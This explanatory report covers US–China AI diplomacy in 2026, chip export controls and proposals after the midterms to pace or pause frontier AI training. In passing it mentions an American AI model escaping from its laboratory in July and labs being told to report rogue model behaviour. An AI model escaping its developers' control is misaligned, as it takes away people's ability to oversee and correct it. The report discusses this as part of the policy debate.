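Five days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Nvidia's second-best AI chip, the H200, remained the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind.

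These controls were the only measure of the period that held back AI training, and they affected only China's. They may also make Chinese training harder to monitor. A Chinese laboratory that rents machines in Malaysia or the Gulf leaves traces with the data centre's owner, whom the American government can pressure. If the laboratory moves to Chinese chips at home, its training becomes slower but much harder to monitor. For roughly this reason, the China commission had argued in 2025 for renting out the best exportable chips through American cloud companies.

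Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on 19 November, with tariffs, farm goods, Iran and Taiwan also on the agenda. Several outlets reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from Trump's interview with NBC, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said it was good to have "at least" that much, and that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The site reported that he also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it.

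Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not include the phrase. In that account, Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole. In Xinhua's longer Chinese report, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", while Xi again said "AI". Neither report describes an agreement on AI guardrails, so it is safest to treat the phrase as one president's summary of a conversation.

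Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use SI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Competition between the two countries would not affect this, he said, because both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

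If Bessent is right, the understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which concerned only the decision to use them. But its wording is weaker. Biden and Xi spoke of human control over that decision, whereas a person can be "involved" in an operation by approving a machine-written plan without understanding it. An officer who clears a list of 500 targets in ten minutes has 1.2 seconds for each. The word "major" also excludes smaller actions, including the drone strikes and cyberattacks where armies have the most reason to hand decisions to machines. Both governments published the 2024 commitment, but this time Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control. The understanding may be real, but an American television interview is weak evidence that China agreed to it.

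### What each result requires

| Result | American account | Chinese account | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** (May, then September) | Left out of the fact sheet in May; in the one in September | Confirmed on 19 May; in the September list | Officials meet and exchange views |
| **Incident channel** (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | A line of communication, with no stated duty to use it |
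| **"Minimum guardrails"** (November) | Trump, in an interview | Not in Xinhua's account | Nothing until someone defines them |
| **Humans in military decisions** (November) | Bessent, in an interview | Only Xi's general call for human control | A person takes part in major operations; no way to check |

All four are substitutes for a limit on training, since a company in either country could still start a training run of any size without violating them. They differ in how useful they would be. A working incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wanted. The military rule covers how armies use AI, so even full compliance would not address an AI that its own developers cannot control. The dialogue could eventually cover any subject, including limits on training, but it could also amount to a yearly exchange of prepared statements.

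As far as either government has described them, all four are also political commitments without legal force, so Trump or Xi could drop them without notice.

### How Trump could want talks and refuse limits

The US government's two positions are less contradictory than they look if the talks were never meant to slow AI development. A hotline and a rule about military decisions deal with accidents and misuse, so an American official can want both while wanting American laboratories to go as fast as possible, just as rival airlines share information about crashes. When Trump said he would rather not "integrate" with China, he probably meant sharing technology, and an incident channel involves very little of that.

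Bessent thought China had agreed to talks because the United States led in AI, and that the United States should therefore keep its lead. He also said this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. On that view, the chip controls and the talks are parts of one policy, in which the United States slows China down where it can and talks to it about the risks that remain.

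Different officials also took different positions. Bessent negotiated the channel and had reason to present it as an achievement. Kratsios, who had told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI, limited what the channel could become. Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had voiced different views on chip restrictions, though Bessent said in November that everyone was committed to the president's instructions. With such differences among its officials, an administration can open a dialogue one week and impose new controls another without anyone having planned the combination.

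Trump saw no reason to cooperate because the United States was ahead in AI, and Bessent thought there would be no talks if China were ahead. If both were right, a joint limit on AI would be very unlikely, because whichever country led would refuse it.

The Cold War suggests that they were not entirely right. In late 1962, when Burns's comparison begins, the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the following summer it agreed to a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American officials accepted the ban partly because fallout harmed Americans no matter who set off the bomb, and partly because a halt can suit the side that is ahead. A country that is ahead therefore has reason to accept a shared limit when its lead does not protect it from the danger.

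The disagreement about AI is largely over whether it has dangers of that kind. If the main threat is criminals using Chinese models, a lead helps, because American defenders can find and fix flaws before those models are good enough to exploit them. A lead does not help against an American model that escapes from its laboratory, as one did in July. Trump called such fears a hoax. Someone who agrees with him has no reason to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres for the sake of a joint limit. His remark about not opening things up is a fair objection to such inspections, although they would also open Chinese sites to Americans.

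### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Aisafetychina argued that the 2026 talks ended a two-year freeze and might lead to something more substantial, though people who welcome the talks do not claim that they limited anything. The 2024 Geneva talks had no second round, but in 2026 AI was on the agenda of three summits in a row. Bessent had proposed exchanging testing norms. If officials from both countries get used to reporting accidents to each other and comparing test results, they will have some of the skills and a little of the trust that a limit on training would need. The specialists consulted after the May summit for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina, were more guarded, and the article described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

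The opposite view is that such talks take the place of a limit. On this view, they let both presidents show concern about AI without burdening their companies, and a hotline may make racing feel safer than it is. American legislators and experts had hoped for a breakthrough in September, and Al Jazeera reported widespread criticism that the opportunity had been wasted. The White House announced the incident channel as that criticism spread.

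The history of the nuclear hotline gives some support to each side. Negotiators signed the partial test ban within two months of the hotline agreement, but they had been discussing a ban since 1958, so the hotline can hardly have caused it. The first agreed limits on long-range missiles took another nine years, and by the mid-1980s the Soviet stockpile had grown to roughly ten times its 1963 size. Small agreements did come before large ones, but the arms race continued for decades alongside them, and AI may not allow that much time.

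The American side's intentions count against the hopeful reading. Kratsios said the dialogue must not lead to governance, and in the same week Trump refused to consider slowing down. But governments do not always keep control of what they start, and the two presidents have given their officials a formal reason to talk about risk. The exchange of testing norms is the part most worth watching, because it would require American and Chinese testers to describe to each other what a dangerous model looks like. There will be little time for that if the dialogue consists only of the presidents' own meetings, as Yonhap guessed when it took the November exchange to mean their meeting in Shenzhen.

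Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Tariffs will probably take up most of the meeting, since the two countries have not finished their agreement to cut duties on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and their trade truce expires on 10 January. The G20 itself is unlikely to help with AI, because the United States has asked members not to govern the technology. The two presidents or their officials will have to define "minimum guardrails" for the term to mean anything.

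## After the midterm elections, November and December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. In the five weeks after the election, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed new limits on AI, the White House added dates to its September accord with the companies, and a Democratic senator called for an immediate pause.

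David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters had asked for a pause. But according to the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly. The election is weak evidence either way, because someone who votes against a data centre may object to electricity bills, noise or AI itself. The campaign groups' poor results may matter more to legislators, who now have less reason to fear the industry's money.

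### What the new majority can and cannot do

The majority party chairs every committee, and a chair largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. The Senate Commerce Committee received both the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and Bernie Sanders's data centre moratorium while Republicans controlled it. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in January under friendlier chairs.

Chairs can also issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents. The law firm WilmerHale expected hearings and subpoenas on AI. These could reveal much that the public has not seen, such as the safety warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed, or the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic. Companies usually comply with subpoenas, but the executive branch often does not, and if a witness defies Congress, the president's Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. House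 Democrats subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019 but did not question him until June 2021.

A limit on AI training would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Under current Senate rules, it would first need 60 votes to end debate. Transformer wrote that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, but that it would still need the president's support. Democrats could attach a limit to a defence or spending bill that Trump wants. He could still veto it, but he would have to reject the rest of the bill too.

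Congress has little control over an international pause. It can fund talks, call for them or demand reports on them, but it cannot negotiate with Beijing or make Trump do so. If he did negotiate a treaty, it would need 67 votes in the Senate, and so support from both parties.

### What the incoming leaders have asked for

Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, organised the September letter asking Trump to negotiate AI guardrails with Xi and a way to verify them. She did not ask for a pause. Elizabeth Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee, which handles export controls. On 23 September, as Democrats pressed Trump over chips, she, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference about Xi's visit (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

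Cantwell's request and Warren's concern about chips are partly in tension. Tighter chip controls would protect the American lead, which makes a short pause less risky, but China wants the controls lifted and would probably ask for that in any negotiation. Sanders, who is in line to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, has gone much further than either senator with his bill to ban superintelligence. His committee could hold hearings on AI and jobs, but the bill would probably go to a different committee.

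In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair of the Democrats' commission on AI, endorsed the July letter in which AI company employees asked the government to help build tools for pacing development. He also wanted "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). A month later he introduced a bill for voluntary guidelines.

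Data centres were the more immediate target. Edwards and Vrabel (2026) reported in *Future of data centers in question as Midterm Election results slam AI* that Democrats and state legislators were already seeking tougher rules for them two days after the election. Such rules might eventually slow AI development, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

### The companies' proposals of 30 November

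On 30 November Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

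Anthropic's delay was a small unilateral pause that required no government action. David Sacks had told frightened companies in September to slow down by themselves, as Anthropic did.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all American laboratories had stopped making progress for six weeks, they would have lost an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But only Anthropic delayed, and it continued its smaller experiments. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

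#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wanted Congress to go further than Anthropic could alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out five principles for a federal law:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test and audit them;
- evaluators must work inside the companies with the access that employees have;
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people;
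- companies must pace development at the frontier.

The first three principles could become law without delaying any training runs. The speed limit would require regulators to know how much of a company's research its AI does, information that George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan wanted CAISI to collect. Only the fifth principle could amount to a limit on training, depending on how Congress wrote it.

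Amodei also wanted states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He rejected the view that liability is enough by itself, which Sacks had come close to arguing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but thought Anthropic's standards were still "woefully inadequate", so a race in which others copied them was not a good bargain.

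Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third. The first reason is a weak objection to a pause that also binds China, but the other two would apply even to a verified joint pause. A week later he said the United States should try for a global pause that included China, though he put the chances very low. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he thinks the danger could come to outweigh the harm of delay, or has partly changed his mind.

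Amodei's plan for China combined talks with pressure. He welcomed the incident hotline, wanted to keep the export controls, and backed three bills to tighten them. Lifland objected that Amodei seemed to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn how to align superintelligence, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States will probably need a deal with China.

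Lifland instead proposes that the United States unilaterally pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The longer the talks took, the more of its lead the United States would lose. If that lead were 6 to 12 months, three months of talks would use up a quarter to a half of it, and Washington and Moscow spent two and a half years negotiating their first limits on long-range missiles. A government that tried Lifland's plan would need to set a date for resuming, or China could gain by prolonging the negotiations.

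#### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

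This could produce a pause without anyone calling it one, because a laboratory that reached a limit without adequate safeguards would have to stop. In 2023, Altman preferred a similar standard-based halt to a fixed pause. But the companies would still have to agree on who judges the safeguards.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Under a compute threshold, a company that finds a better algorithm can build a more capable model without using more chips. A perplexity limit would fix that weakness because the company would have to stop at the same score however few chips it used.

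Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but thought the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable. He also expected it to push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A joint limit with China would face a further problem, because inspectors can look for large clusters of chips from outside but must run a model to measure its perplexity. Each country would therefore have to give the other access to its best systems.

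The companies would probably also need an antitrust exemption from the US government, or a law that imposes the limit on everyone. Neither would bind a Chinese laboratory unless the United States and China reached an agreement.

### The White House sets dates for the accord

Three days later, on 3 December, officials from the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council, also attended. The task force had begun work in October by telling laboratories to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

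The companies accepted the following dates, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
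| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its September promises, but they don't make the promises binding, and no date is set for the auditors' findings. Each company will set its own standards for the auditor to check, and will hire the auditor a month before those standards are due.

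The accord is therefore still a substitute for a pause. Anthropic expects to begin pretraining its next model in January, possibly before the minimum standards are due, and the accord would not prevent this.

The White House statement covered the accord and cryptography, where AI companies had recently found weaknesses. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement did not address Amodei's principles or OpenAI's limits, although Anthropic and OpenAI were both in the room. It also left international policy as it was after the Shenzhen summit in November, when Trump said he opposed strong regulation.

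### Slotkin's call for a pause

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, went much further in an interview that TIME published on 7 December. She called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models and building new data centres, and for a halt to sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She described this as a matter of national security, the reason officials had usually given for refusing a pause.

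Her pause would take effect immediately, so the United States would begin it without waiting for China to agree. Congress could let the pause lapse if China refused to stop within a certain time. The ban on chip sales is meant to slow China directly instead of asking it to stop.

If American progress stopped and Chinese progress fell to a fraction *c* of its normal speed, an American lead of *L* months would last *L* ÷ *c* months. If losing American chips slowed Chinese laboratories by a quarter, for example, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last 8 to 16 months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies were buying few of the American chips still open to them, and the November rules had already restricted their remote access to better ones, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported. Slotkin's pause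 would therefore still face the objection that China would catch up, though somewhat later.

Amodei had made that objection the day before TIME published the interview, when he opposed a pause by American companies alone. Slotkin could reply that a lead is of little use if nobody can control the models, but in that case the United States would also need China to stop.

Enforcing her pause would require a law defining which models count as the most advanced, as the Sanders–Casar bill does with a compute threshold, and an agency able to inspect laboratories and punish violations. Trump could veto such a law, so she is unlikely to get the immediate pause she wants.

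Slotkin's other proposal, a Joint Committee on AI, has better prospects. It would have members from both parties and both houses, and is modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. Slotkin (2026) wrote that it would have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry", though a committee can only send bills to the two houses, not pass laws itself. The atomic energy committee was powerful because it handled nearly all nuclear legislation, but the 1946 law that created it gave enforcement to a separate Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's nuclear material. An AI committee without such an agency could question companies about a training run but not stop it.

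The committee also became one of nuclear power's strongest supporters, which is a warning for people who want limits. Congress abolished it in 1977 after years of complaints that it was too close to the industry.

Even so, this may be the part of Slotkin's plan that Democrats can achieve without Trump. Congress controls its own committees and could probably create the joint committee by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The new chairs may be a bigger obstacle, because it would take over some of the AI bills they are about to control.
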